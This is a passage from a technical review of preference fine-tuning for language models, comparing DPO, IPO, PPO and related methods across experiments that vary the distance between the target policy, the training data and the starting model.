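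Song and colleagues repeated the test in a larger simulation, with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 pairs drawn from 50 of the responses. The best response was not among those 50, but both DPO and online reinforcement learning made it more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. In their other simulation, the responses shared no features, so the data gave DPO no information about which unseen responses were good.

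### From worst cases to typical runs

A lower bound such as the one by Zhao and colleagues means that, for a given level of coverage, some problem is at least as hard as the bound states. A developer can't use it to determine whether a particular dataset belongs to such a problem. DPO succeeds in the linear example, where the largest ratio is infinite, but makes the model worse in the one-parameter example, where it is only 8, so no threshold on that ratio could classify both runs correctly.

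The examples by Rashidinejad and Tian concern one prompt, whereas a preference dataset has thousands, often with a single pair each. If every prompt were a separate problem like theirs, training would fail by chance on about a tenth of them, and the average loss per prompt would be at least 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer would probably not notice this in an average score, though the loss could be serious on the prompts where training failed. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so labels on similar prompts may correct a mistaken label, or the mistake may spread to those prompts.

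The email example with the missing apology suggests that the distance affects only how large the loss from a bad guess about missing responses can be. When $\beta$ fell from 1 to 0.25, the loss from wrongly assuming a reward of 0 rose from 0.01 to 0.82, but the assumption was just as likely to be wrong as before. How often a trained model guesses badly depends on how it generalizes.

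## Experiments that move the target away from the starting model

Worst-case proofs don't show how a typical run behaves when the target is far from the starting model. An experiment can test this by keeping the starting model fixed, changing the reward so that the best responses become rarer under that model, and training again. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to this experiment.

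They describe each training problem by two conditions. The first is how far the peak of the reward lies from the reference policy's usual responses, which they would measure by any divergence between $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\exp(r)$. This divergence leaves out $\beta$, so it is not quite the distance from the reference policy to the target policy, but both grow as the peak moves away. The second is how much the preference data overlap with the reference policy, measured by the average probability that policy assigns to the dataset's responses. This is data-model mismatch at the start of training. Neither condition is the target-data distance, although the first can stand in for it when the reference policy generated the data.

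### A bandit with two reward peaks

Their simplest problem is a bandit in which the prompt is one token from a vocabulary of 100 and the response is a string of ten tokens. Token number $a$ earns

$$\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a-c}{10}\right)^{2}\right),$$

and the reward of a response is the mean over its ten tokens. The reference policy follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, and its most common token is about number 15. Tajwar and colleagues put the reward peak $c$ either at 20, close to that token, or at 70, out in the tail.

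We can calculate how far the peak moved from these formulas. Token 70 is about eight times rarer than token 20 under the reference policy, so if the ten tokens are independent, a response of all 70s is about a billion times rarer than one of all 20s. The problem is easier than that ratio suggests, because roughly one token in twenty falls within ten places of 70 and earns part of the reward.

The learner was a transformer with 0.9 million parameters, trained by best-of-N. For each prompt, it generated ten responses and learned to imitate the one with the highest reward. The experimenters varied how long it trained on old responses before generating new ones. Old responses slowed learning in both problems, severely with the peak at 70 and much less with the peak at 20.

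The learner had access to the true reward throughout, so errors in a fitted reward, which most of the theory is about, can't explain the slowdown. A more likely cause is that old samples contain few responses near a distant peak, so the learner has little to imitate until it moves closer and samples again.

### Three length tasks

Tajwar and colleagues then tested language models, with a true reward that depended only on answer length. They trained the models against a reward model fitted to comparisons, as in practice, but could still measure the true reward.

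In Min Length, the shorter response always wins, so the best possible answer is empty. In Mode Length, the response closer to 203, the average length in the dataset, wins. Skew Length also prefers shorter responses, but the experimenters cut each response in the data, with 95 percent probability, to a length drawn from an exponential distribution. They left the rest as the starting model had written them.

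The table translates these tasks into the three gaps that matter here. The last row is a combination that they did not run.

| Task | Target to reference | Data to reference | Target to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode Length | Near | Near | Near |
| Min Length | Far | Near | Far |
| Skew Length | Far | Far | Nearer than in Min Length |
| Mode Length reward with truncated data | Near | Far | Far |

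The PPO experiments varied the number of responses generated at a time from 64 to 256 and used 64 for each update. In Min Length, smaller batches, which kept the samples fresher, led to shorter answers in fewer updates. Fresh samples helped more in Skew Length, at least on the fitted reward. In Mode Length, batch size made almost no difference, and the same was true of two other algorithms, REINFORCE (a basic form of reinforcement learning) and reward-weighted regression (RWR), which imitates sampled responses in proportion to an exponential of their reward. The main exception was that the most on-policy runs were sometimes unstable.

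Even the largest of these batches lasts only four updates, so no response was more than three updates old. These comparisons therefore cover only slight staleness, far less than in training on a fixed dataset. The appendix has a comparison that includes offline training. The figures after ± are the reported spreads.

| Method | Bandit with rare peak, reward (maximum 1) | Min Length, final length | Skew Length, final length |
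|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO (bandit) or DPO (length) | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 11.8 ± 14.0 |
| PPO | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 20.5 ± 25.4 | 15.8 ± 11.1 |
| On-policy RWR | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 65.5 ± 36.7 | 15.8 ± 9.3 |
| On-policy IPO (bandit) or DPO (length) | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Truncation in Skew Length moves the data towards short answers, so if the distance between the target and the data decided the outcome, every method should have come closer to zero there than in Min Length. On-policy RWR did so by a wide margin. Offline DPO rose from 1.0 in Min Length to 11.8 in Skew Length, although the spread is larger than the difference. It also stopped improving sooner, after 0.12 hours compared with 1.3 hours in Min Length.

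Offline DPO probably did so well in Min Length because the reward is easy to extrapolate. Every pair favours the shorter answer, and the same rule holds down to an empty one. The linear example by Song and colleagues also succeeded through extrapolation, with no data on the best response.

Mismatch may explain the poorer result in Skew Length. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes how DPO can stall when both responses in a pair are very unlikely under the model. According to the paper, early updates make the log ratios so large that the sigmoid in the loss flattens out, and the model stops learning before it can properly tell the two responses apart. The proposed remedy is again to fine-tune on the preferred responses first. Tajwar and colleagues did not test whether DPO stalled in this way in Skew Length.

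The missing row would have been the most useful for separating the three gaps. In it, a model that already gives answers of the right length would train on truncated ones, so the target would be near the reference policy and far from the data. Rashidinejad and Tian's proof that training can spoil a good model covers this kind of case. If such a run went badly, the cause could not be the distance between target and reference, which is the distance that changes between Mode Length and Min Length.

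The design has other limits as a test of whether distance predicts failure. The peak takes two positions in the bandit and two in the length tasks, and Tajwar and colleagues report no divergence value for any of them, so the results can't show at what distance training starts to fail. They also tuned $\beta$ for each method, when they could have varied it to move the target in small steps. Every final length in the table is far below 203, so these runs fell short of the best answer or reached it slowly. None shows over-optimization or a model that ended up worse than it started.

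### Pushing down bad responses

Offline methods also differed from one another. DPO and IPO lower the probability of a losing response relative to the winning one, an effect that Tajwar and colleagues call a negative gradient. Purely supervised methods only raise the probability of good responses. The simplest, Pref-FT, fine-tunes only on the winning responses.

In Min Length and Skew Length, DPO produced much shorter answers than Pref-FT or an offline version of RWR. In Mode Length, all three did about equally well. In the bandit, offline IPO beat best-of-N and RWR, and its lead over RWR was smaller when the reward peak was close to the reference policy's peak. To test whether the negative gradient was responsible, the experimenters added a term to best-of-N that lowers the probability of the nine rejected responses. Best-of-N then did nearly as well as IPO. In a simpler bandit with one-token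 responses and a nearby peak, however, plain best-of-N did better than IPO.

How much a distant peak hurt offline training depended heavily on the loss. A developer who knew only the distance could not have predicted that DPO would reach a length of 1.0 in Min Length while Pref-FT's outputs stayed much longer on the same data.

DPO can lower the probability of losing responses without raising that of winning ones. When the bandit dataset had few prompts, IPO made the winning responses more likely and the losing ones less likely. With more prompts, the winning responses also became less likely, and the probability moved to responses outside the data. Tajwar and colleagues point out that such extrapolation may produce good or bad responses.

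They saw both patterns in full-scale training. For AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of everyday instructions, they sampled two responses per prompt from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and used a separate "gold" reward model to label the winner and loser. DPO made both the winners and the losers less likely. For UltraFeedback, a larger dataset with responses from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they started from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and DPO made the winners more likely and the losers less likely. They think the larger model and the greater contrast between the paired responses explain the difference.

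DPO raised the gold reward more than Pref-FT on both datasets, and fresher samples helped RWR and REINFORCE on AlpacaFarm. These results agree with the length tasks, but Tajwar and colleagues did not move the target in these experiments. They infer that it lies away from the reference policy, based on earlier evidence that preference labels favour long responses. The runs therefore show which methods work better on these datasets, but they are only indirect evidence that distance is the reason.

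### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

Tajwar and colleagues explain why fresh samples and negative gradients both help by comparing the two directions of the KL divergence. On-policy reinforcement learning minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, as the formula for $J$ in the first section implies. This direction is mode-seeking, because a policy can achieve a low divergence by concentrating on some of the good responses. Supervised methods minimize the opposite direction, from a reweighted version of the data to the policy, which is mode-covering because it penalizes the policy for assigning low probability to any response in the reweighted data. DPO and IPO minimize neither quantity exactly, but Tajwar and colleagues argue that the negative gradient in both methods has a similar mode-seeking effect.

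Given enough time, both directions lead to the target if the model can represent it. They differ along the way. Suppose each response has its own logit, let $p$ be its current probability and $q$ its probability under the target, and take one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$. Apart from a constant shared by all responses, the change in $\log p$ is

$$\eta\,(q-p) \quad\text{for the mode-covering direction,}$$

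$$\eta\,p\left[\log\frac{q}{p}+\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\right] \quad\text{for the mode-seeking direction.}$$

Tajwar and colleagues use these formulas to prove that mode-seeking steps move probability more aggressively in several cases. For example, if two responses are equally likely now but the target favours one of them, the mode-seeking step separates them faster. The proof requires their current probability to exceed a value between their two target probabilities, so it does not cover a response that is rare now but common under the target, as can happen when the target is far from the starting model.

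The harder email example, with $\beta = 0.25$, shows how much this matters.

| Response | Now, $p$ | Target, $q$ | Mode-covering change | Mode-seeking change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brush-off | 0.900 | 0.005 | $-0.895\,\eta$ | $-0.367\,\eta$ |
| Plain apology | 0.099 | 0.032 | $-0.067\,\eta$ | $+0.356\,\eta$ |
| Dated apology | 0.001 | 0.963 | $+0.962\,\eta$ | $+0.012\,\eta$ |

The mode-seeking step mostly turns brush-offs into plain apologies. It barely favours the dated apology, because the factor $p$ in front of the bracket is only 0.001. The mode-covering step directly favours the dated apology if the data contain one. So the theory does not explain why on-policy sampling helped most with distant peaks in the experiments. It may have helped because those rewards rise gradually. A model that shortens its answers a little will sample somewhat shorter ones next time, whereas the email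 example has no intermediate steps between a plain apology and a dated one.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, found a setting in which stale samples are better. Their bandit learner imitates its own responses in proportion to their reward and generates new ones after every $S$ updates, so it is fully on-policy when $S = 1$. If the best of $K$ responses starts with a small probability $x$, the on-policy learner needs at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ updates to get close to the best policy. A learner with $S$ of order $1/x$ needs at most on the order of $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$. For three responses and $x = 0.001$, these bounds are about a million and 7,000 updates, ignoring constants.

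The on-policy learner is slow because it first moves towards the second-best response and makes the best one even rarer. In a simulation with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0.3, it quickly reached a reward of about 0.7 and stayed there for a long time. With $S = 512$, the learner's reward rose steadily to nearly 1. When the best response made up 90 percent of responses at the start, the choice of $S$ made almost no difference, which agrees with Mode Length.

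The number of samples may explain the conflict over distant peaks. Wang and colleagues calculate every update from exact averages, so a response with probability 0.001 always has some influence. In the bandit of Tajwar and colleagues, the learner gets ten responses per prompt, which would usually not include one that rare. Both stale learners also refresh their data eventually, which an offline method never does. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a certain family of structured rewards, a learner that can only query rewards for responses from a fixed distribution improves no faster than logarithmically over a range of budgets, while an on-policy learner improves polynomially.

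### Later experiments that move the target

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) moved the target while removing the gap between it and the data. In their task, ParityMNIST, a small network sees a handwritten digit and can answer with any digit of the same parity. Many distributions of answers are therefore perfectly accurate, and some are much closer than others to the network's existing distribution. They had first trained the network on pictures of clothing as well, and measured how much of its skill with those pictures it lost.

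In the supervised runs, the labels came from the target distribution, so only the distance from the target to the starting model varied. The network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning when the experimenters picked the accurate distribution closest to the starting model, and more when they used arbitrary accurate labels. Training toward a distant target can therefore damage a network's other abilities, though not its performance on the task being trained, even when the data match the target perfectly.

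Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether negative gradients affect forgetting, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and science questions. An on-policy method that only imitated correct answers retained about as much as one that also made wrong answers less likely. SimPO, an offline method with a negative gradient, behaved like ordinary supervised training. They conclude that on-policy data, rather than negative gradients, protect old abilities. This is compatible with the length tasks, where negative gradients helped the model reach a new target but nobody measured what it forgot.

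Whether mode-seeking training preserves more existing knowledge than mode-covering training also depends on the starting model. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) simulated a target with an old peak for existing knowledge and a new peak for the new task. When the starting policy had a single peak, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under mode-covering training and 0.70 under mode-seeking training by the time it had learned the new peak. When the starting policy had two peaks, it lost 0.12 under mode-covering training and almost nothing under mode-seeking training. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a stronger result for two peaks, that mode-covering training on new data alone ends with no weight on the old peak.

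Their experiments with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters resembled the two-peak case. After training on general-knowledge questions, for example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost an average of 38.5 percentage points on other tasks with supervised training and none with reinforcement learning. The supervised data came from a larger model, so the two methods differed in data source as well as objective.

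The closest repeat of Min Length on a larger model is in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), which tests whether a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning can be shortened without losing accuracy on mathematics problems. Supervised training on continually refreshed responses quickly shortened the reasoning and preserved accuracy, while training on a fixed offline dataset shortened it only a little and reduced accuracy substantially. Unlike the earlier length tasks, this experiment also measures answer quality. But it has only one target, so we can't tell whether accuracy would have fallen less if the desired length had been closer to the model's usual one.

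## Experiments that change where the preference data come from

An experimenter can also change the distance between target and data by taking the responses from a different source while keeping the starting model, the judge and $\beta$ fixed. If coverage of the target decides how well training goes, a model should learn more from the source with better coverage. But when Tang and colleagues saved the responses on which an online learner had trained successfully and gave them to an offline learner in random order, the better coverage brought little improvement over ordinary offline training.

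### The same responses in a different order

The experiment used four public datasets, for summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat. A preference model with 11 billion parameters, trained on the original labels, relabelled every pair in place of human judges. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters. Before alignment training, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned it on both the winning and the losing responses from all four datasets, so its outputs resembled the data.

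The offline learner applied the IPO loss to the relabelled pairs. The online learner applied the same loss to its own responses, using labels from a proxy preference model that was the same size as the policy and fitted to the same relabelled pairs. The final score was how often the 11-billion-parameter model judged a policy's answers better than those of a fixed strong policy.

Both learners over-optimized. At the same drift, the online learner generally had the higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four tasks. The difference was largest in summarization and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline learner is unlikely to be the cause, since it was tuned over learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, while the online learner used one fixed configuration.

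To test whether coverage was responsible, the experimenters saved all of the roughly 128,000 pairs from the online run. Training a fresh copy of the starting model on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, except for small numerical differences between machines. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the gap between offline and online training remained. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance, so the responses don't have to come from the latest version of the policy.

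The shuffled dataset contains the same responses as the online run, so both are equally far from a given target policy by any measure. Shuffling changes how well the data match the model at each update. In the original order, every pair comes from roughly the current policy. After shuffling, the model may have to learn early in training from answers that only a well-trained model would give, and later from answers it has stopped giving. The two runs also differ in IPO's target, which depends on the data distribution and so keeps moving in an online run but is fixed for a shuffled dataset.

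### Pairs from a strong policy

Shuffling also moves some of the early, weak responses to the end of training, where they might hurt performance. Tang and colleagues tested this by sampling both responses in every pair from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labelling the pairs with the 11-billion-parameter model. Offline training on these pairs raised the win rate only slightly above the starting model's, leaving it far below the final online policy's.

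These data probably lie closer to the target than the original dataset, so good coverage of the target was evidently not enough. The harder email example suggests a reason. Suppose every pair consists of a plain apology and a dated apology. At $\beta = 0.25$, these two responses make up 99.5 percent of the target's output, but no pair includes the brush-off. If each response has its own logit, training raises the dated apology's logit, lowers the plain apology's by the same amount, and leaves the brush-off's unchanged. Even with unlimited labels, the trained policy gives the brush-off 94 percent of the time. Mean reward rises from 0.10 to 0.17, compared with 2.92 for the target. At $\beta = 1$, mean reward falls to 0.05 because the share of plain apologies falls by more than the share of dated ones rises.

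Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, describe a conflict built into relative signals. Even when both responses are better than the model's usual output, the loss pushes down the probability of one of them. Their method gives each response a separate numerical target, based on the share of the starting model's responses that the response beats, so two good responses can both become more likely.

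Tang and colleagues regard the result as a failure of existing theory, which they read as predicting an improvement on the strong policy that generated the data. They suspect the theory fails because it assumes that this policy can produce every response, whereas in practice its samples cover a small part of what is possible. But IPO's target may itself fall well short of the strong policy. Its formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $\exp(p/\beta)$, where $p$ is the chance of beating a response from the data. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response as good as the strong policy's ($p = 0.5$) gets about 150 times the weight of one that always loses. If the starting model gives such responses once in a thousand attempts and its other responses always lose, the target gives them only 13 percent of the time.

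Two further datasets drew the two responses in each pair from different sources. One paired responses from the online policy after 800 updates with responses from the same policy after 4,000. This widened the quality gap between the responses but did not help the offline learner. The other paired responses from the policy after 800 updates with responses from the starting model. It worked clearly better, but it did not consistently beat the original dataset, which already resembles pairs of responses from the starting model because of the initial fine-tuning.

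When used to judge the original pairs, the offline policies picked the winner 60 to 70 percent of the time and the online policies slightly under half the time, so the offline learner was not failing at its own objective. Among the offline runs, accuracy on these pairs correlated little with answer quality. The proxy preference model was much more accurate than either kind of policy on the online learner's responses, but its accuracy declined as the learner moved away from the original data. This may partly explain why the online runs also over-optimized.

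### Where coverage explains more

When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a supervised loss that imitates the winner of each pair, online training still beat ordinary offline training on two of the three tasks they report. But offline training on the shuffled responses now matched online training across the range of drift that the runs reached. With this loss, performance depended on which responses the data contained and little on their order. One possible reason is that a good response is worth imitating at any stage of training, whereas a comparison is most useful while the model is still likely to give one of the two responses.

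Chat was an exception even with IPO, because shuffled data brought the offline learner much closer to the online one there. With the supervised loss, the ordinary offline dataset was enough for chat and did slightly better at high drift.

Coverage also explained more in larger models. As the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training shrank on two of three tasks, while the gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank more slowly. Because computing power was limited, the larger models were trained with smaller batches and fewer updates, so size was not the only difference. Still, the shuffled-data result may be partly specific to small models.

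### When other models' responses work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* that whether a model learns most from its own responses depends on the model, so a close match between the data and the current model is not always best. They trained three models with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through alignment training, while Zephyr (a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

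The off-policy data were UltraFeedback pairs, which come from a range of other models. For the on-policy data, the model in training answered the same prompts twice. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both sets of answers. Each model trained for two rounds, with every combination of the two data sources. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's own. A statistical correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

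| Starting point | Win rate before | After UltraFeedback pairs | After own pairs | Comparisons won by own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Llama-3 after UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 66% |
| Llama-3 after own pairs | 34.0 | 36.4 | 44.5 | 69% |
| Zephyr | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Zephyr after UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 66% |
| Zephyr after own pairs | 13.7 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 58% |
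| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |
| Phi-2 after UltraFeedback | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 25% |
| Phi-2 after own pairs | 4.2 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 23% |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr gained more from UltraFeedback at first, but after a round of training on UltraFeedback, its own responses became much more useful. Phi-2 did better with UltraFeedback each time, and training on its own responses made it slightly worse in two cases. The differences for Phi-2 are small, though. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 5 percent has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points.

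Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing alignment into two stages. The model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality responses to refine what it has learned.

### The boundary test

To tell which stage a model is in, Sun and colleagues ask whether the model or the source of the off-policy data lies nearer to an ideal distribution $\pi_G$. They define $\pi_G$ by the condition

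$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1|x)-\log\pi_G(y_2|x)\big),$$

which under the Bradley-Terry model means that $\pi_G$ is proportional to $\exp(r)$. This is not the target policy $\pi^*$, because it leaves out both the reference policy and $\beta$. The two coincide if $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy gives every response the same probability, but in general they differ.

The KL divergence from $\pi_G$ cannot be computed, so the test compares rankings instead. A distribution counts as nearer to $\pi_G$ if, given two responses, it more often assigns the higher probability to the one the preference model prefers. For each prompt, the test takes two responses from the model and two from the dataset, and compares each model response with each dataset response. It assumes that each source assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the other's. In a check on the nine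 starting points, the model did so in 84 to 97 percent of comparisons.

With this assumption the probabilities drop out, and the test counts how often the preference model ranks the model's response higher. If it does so in more than half of the comparisons, the paper recommends training on the model's own responses. (The paper prints the formula for this score the other way round, but its algorithm and results fit the version given here.) The test takes about 3 percent as much computation as one pass of DPO training.

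The derivation starts from a distance but ends with a comparison of quality. A model that always gave the single best answer would win every comparison, but it would be far from $\pi_G$, which spreads its probability over many good answers.

The test identified the better source for eight of the nine starting points in the table. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, where a result of 58 percent favored the model's own responses but UltraFeedback worked better. Sun and colleagues attribute the error to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which a stronger judge rated below UltraFeedback's. In six further cases, with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test correctly favored UltraFeedback every time, though some of the differences were well under a point.

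That makes 14 correct out of 15, but always choosing UltraFeedback would have been correct in 11. The model's win rate before training does even better in hindsight. The model's own responses were the better source whenever that win rate was 20.8 or higher, and UltraFeedback was better whenever it was 13.7 or lower. This pattern may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that the score mostly reflects how good the model already is.

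The test was also right in eight of nine cases with SLiC-HF, another offline preference loss. The one exception was the worst failure in the study. After one round on UltraFeedback, Llama-3 won 66 percent of the comparisons, but a second round on its own responses cut its win rate from 28.9 to 12.7 percent, despite low data-model mismatch. Sun and colleagues suspect the loss function, since DPO did not collapse in the same situation.

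### Another model's responses as a control

UltraFeedback differs from a model's own responses in several ways at once. To separate these differences, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on a third dataset, in which Llama-3 generated both responses in each pair. These data are off-policy for Zephyr, but as with on-policy data, all the responses come from one model. Llama-3's responses were also better, with a strong judge preferring them to the winning UltraFeedback responses 59 percent of the time.

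| Data for Zephyr | First round, from 8.1 | Second round, from 20.8 |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 23.8 |
| Written by Llama-3 | 13.5 | 29.3 |
| Written by Zephyr | 13.7 | 33.3 |

In the first round, Llama-3's responses were no more useful than Zephyr's own, despite large differences in quality and mismatch. Sun and colleagues conclude that Zephyr needed diversity at this stage. They measure diversity by the difference in log-probability between the winning and the losing response, which fluctuated widely for UltraFeedback and stayed near zero for the other two datasets. This measures contrast within pairs rather than variety across the dataset. UltraFeedback pairs have more contrast partly because they match the highest-rated of four responses with one of the other three at random, whereas the on-policy pairs were two samples from one model.

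In the second round, Llama-3's responses helped more than UltraFeedback, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that data quality matters. Zephyr's own responses helped more still, although Llama-3's were probably better in quality. A close match between the data and the model may therefore help at that stage, apart from any effect of quality.

### Mixing the two sources

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) tried to vary only the source of the responses by keeping the number of pairs constant and labeling everything with one reward model. For on-policy pairs, they sampled several responses from the starting model and kept the best and the worst, which gives more contrast than two random samples.

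| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Tülu 3 8B, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.5 | 24.4 | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| Off-policy DPO | 14.2 | 27.9 | 14.7 | 24.8 |
| On-policy DPO | 15.2 | 27.3 | 15.3 | 25.1 |
| Half from each source | 20.6 | 29.4 | 21.1 | 29.1 |

On-policy and off-policy data worked almost equally well for both models. The simple rule based on starting win rates does not carry over here, because it would have predicted a clear advantage for UltraFeedback with Tülu and for on-policy data with Llama. The extra contrast in these on-policy pairs may explain part of the difference.

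The overall results were nearly tied, but the better data source depended on the type of prompt. With Llama, on-policy data gave higher win rates on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (7.0), while off-policy data did better on creative writing (2.9) and personal recommendations (3.3). Differences in answer length did not explain this. Each category contains only some of the 805 prompts, so the differences, especially the smaller ones, could be noise. If the pattern is real, a single distance averaged over all prompts could not predict it.

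An equal mixture beat either source alone in all four settings, and also beat other proportions. To test whether greater variety was responsible, Li and Khashabi made Llama's own responses more varied. Sampling them at higher temperatures, which makes a model's word choices more random, gave slightly lower win rates. Asking the model for varied answers lowered the win rate to 21.4, below the starting model's 24.4. These varied responses had much lower rewards than the mixture, averaging about $-10$ compared with $-3.4$. The mixture's advantage may therefore come from better responses rather than more varied ones.

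They also compared ways of selecting a fraction of UltraFeedback for off-policy training. One kept the pairs with the highest total reward, and another kept the pairs most probable under the starting model, to reduce the mismatch between data and model. Selecting by reward gave the best win rate at every fraction from 10 to 40 percent, but not at 50 percent. However, mismatch was measured by summing the log-probabilities of both responses, which tends to favour short responses, so the test may partly have compared high-reward pairs with short ones.

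### Borrowing the first few words

Better responses usually come from another model, so a gain in quality normally brings more mismatch. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) get most of the gain with little of the mismatch by having a strong model, Qwen2.5-72B, write the first 2 to 8 tokens of a response and the model in training write the rest. They had noticed that the reward of a response's first 100 tokens correlates strongly with the reward of the whole response (0.81), which suggested that a good opening leads to a good answer.

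They measured mismatch with a consistency weight from earlier work. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to token number $t$ of the response, and let $s_t$ be the average probability of a token that the model itself would sample at that point. For a response of $T$ tokens, the weight is the geometric mean of the ratios:

$$w=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_t}{s_t}\right)^{1/T}.$$

The weight is therefore close to 1 for the model's own text and lower for text it finds surprising.

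For each prompt, they sampled five responses, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. They also asked the model to rewrite Qwen's whole answer in its own style. The table gives the results for DPO with Gemma-2-9B, which started with win rates of 47.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 41.1 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

| Who wrote the responses | Mean reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
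|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen's first tokens, then Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
| Gemma, rewriting Qwen's answer | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |

This experiment comes closer than the others in this section to varying quality and mismatch separately. The lower three rows have nearly the same reward, and the win rate falls as the responses become less consistent with Gemma. The top two rows have nearly the same consistency, and the win rate rises with reward. Both factors seem to matter, and for the rewritten answers, the gain from one roughly offsets the loss from the other.

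The comparison with Gemma's own responses may overstate the new method's advantage. Wang and colleagues tuned the new method's learning rate and prefix length, but for on-policy training they used settings recommended in earlier work. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 0.8 to keep the text consistent, though the method still scored 70.6 at 0.8. As they lengthened the borrowed prefix, reward rose quickly over the first ten tokens and slowly after that, while consistency kept falling. Win rates were highest with prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens.

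The drop in score from using off-policy data also depended heavily on which model generated the responses. Gemma scored 65.8 with responses from Qwen and 65.9 with those from Llama-3.3-70B, but only 57.2 with those from Athene-70B. All three are strong models, so a label such as "off-policy" is too coarse to predict the result. Even the lowest score was well above the starting model's.

For a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model similar to Zephyr, training on responses from Qwen worked much better than training on the model's own responses. This conflicts with the explanation that a weak model learns little from pairs of two good responses. As in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, both responses in each pair came from a far stronger model, yet here the weaker model learned a lot. The email example gave each response its own logit, but a model with billions of shared weights may generalize from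 comparisons between good answers in a way that a 770-million-parameter model does not.

### Responses from a weaker model

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested outside data in several European languages. They translated 20,000 prompts into six languages besides English, and EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model, answered each prompt 64 times. A reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the winner, and the answer that scored closest to two standard deviations below the mean became the loser. For the off-policy version, they trained EuroLLM on answers from aya-3B, a model one third its size.

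The table shows how much EuroLLM's score on EuroEval, a collection of language and knowledge tests, changed after joint training on all seven languages.

| Language | DPO, own answers | DPO, aya-3B's answers | Imitating own best answer | Imitating aya-3B's best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 | +1.3 | −6.3 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 | −0.9 | −3.4 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −6.0 |
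| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −6.4 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 | −2.7 | −7.5 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 | +5.0 | −7.4 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −10.3 |

DPO gained an average of 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own answers and 0.2 points with aya-3B's, and aya-3B's gave the better result in Danish and Italian. Zhang and colleagues see a sharp contrast here and conclude that what matters is whether the model wrote the data itself, not how good the data are. Such small and inconsistent differences hardly support that conclusion. The comparison also didn't hold quality constant, since aya-3B is a smaller model than EuroLLM. In addition, aya-3B was sampled at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM at 0.7, so aya-3B's 64 answers to each prompt were probably much more alike than EuroLLM's.

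The source of the answers mattered far more for supervised fine-tuning than for DPO. Training EuroLLM to imitate its own best answers left its average score unchanged, while training it to imitate aya-3B's lowered the score by 6.8 points. DPO on answers from the same source avoided this drop. However, the supervised runs also used a learning rate 40 times as high as DPO's, so they may have moved the model much further.

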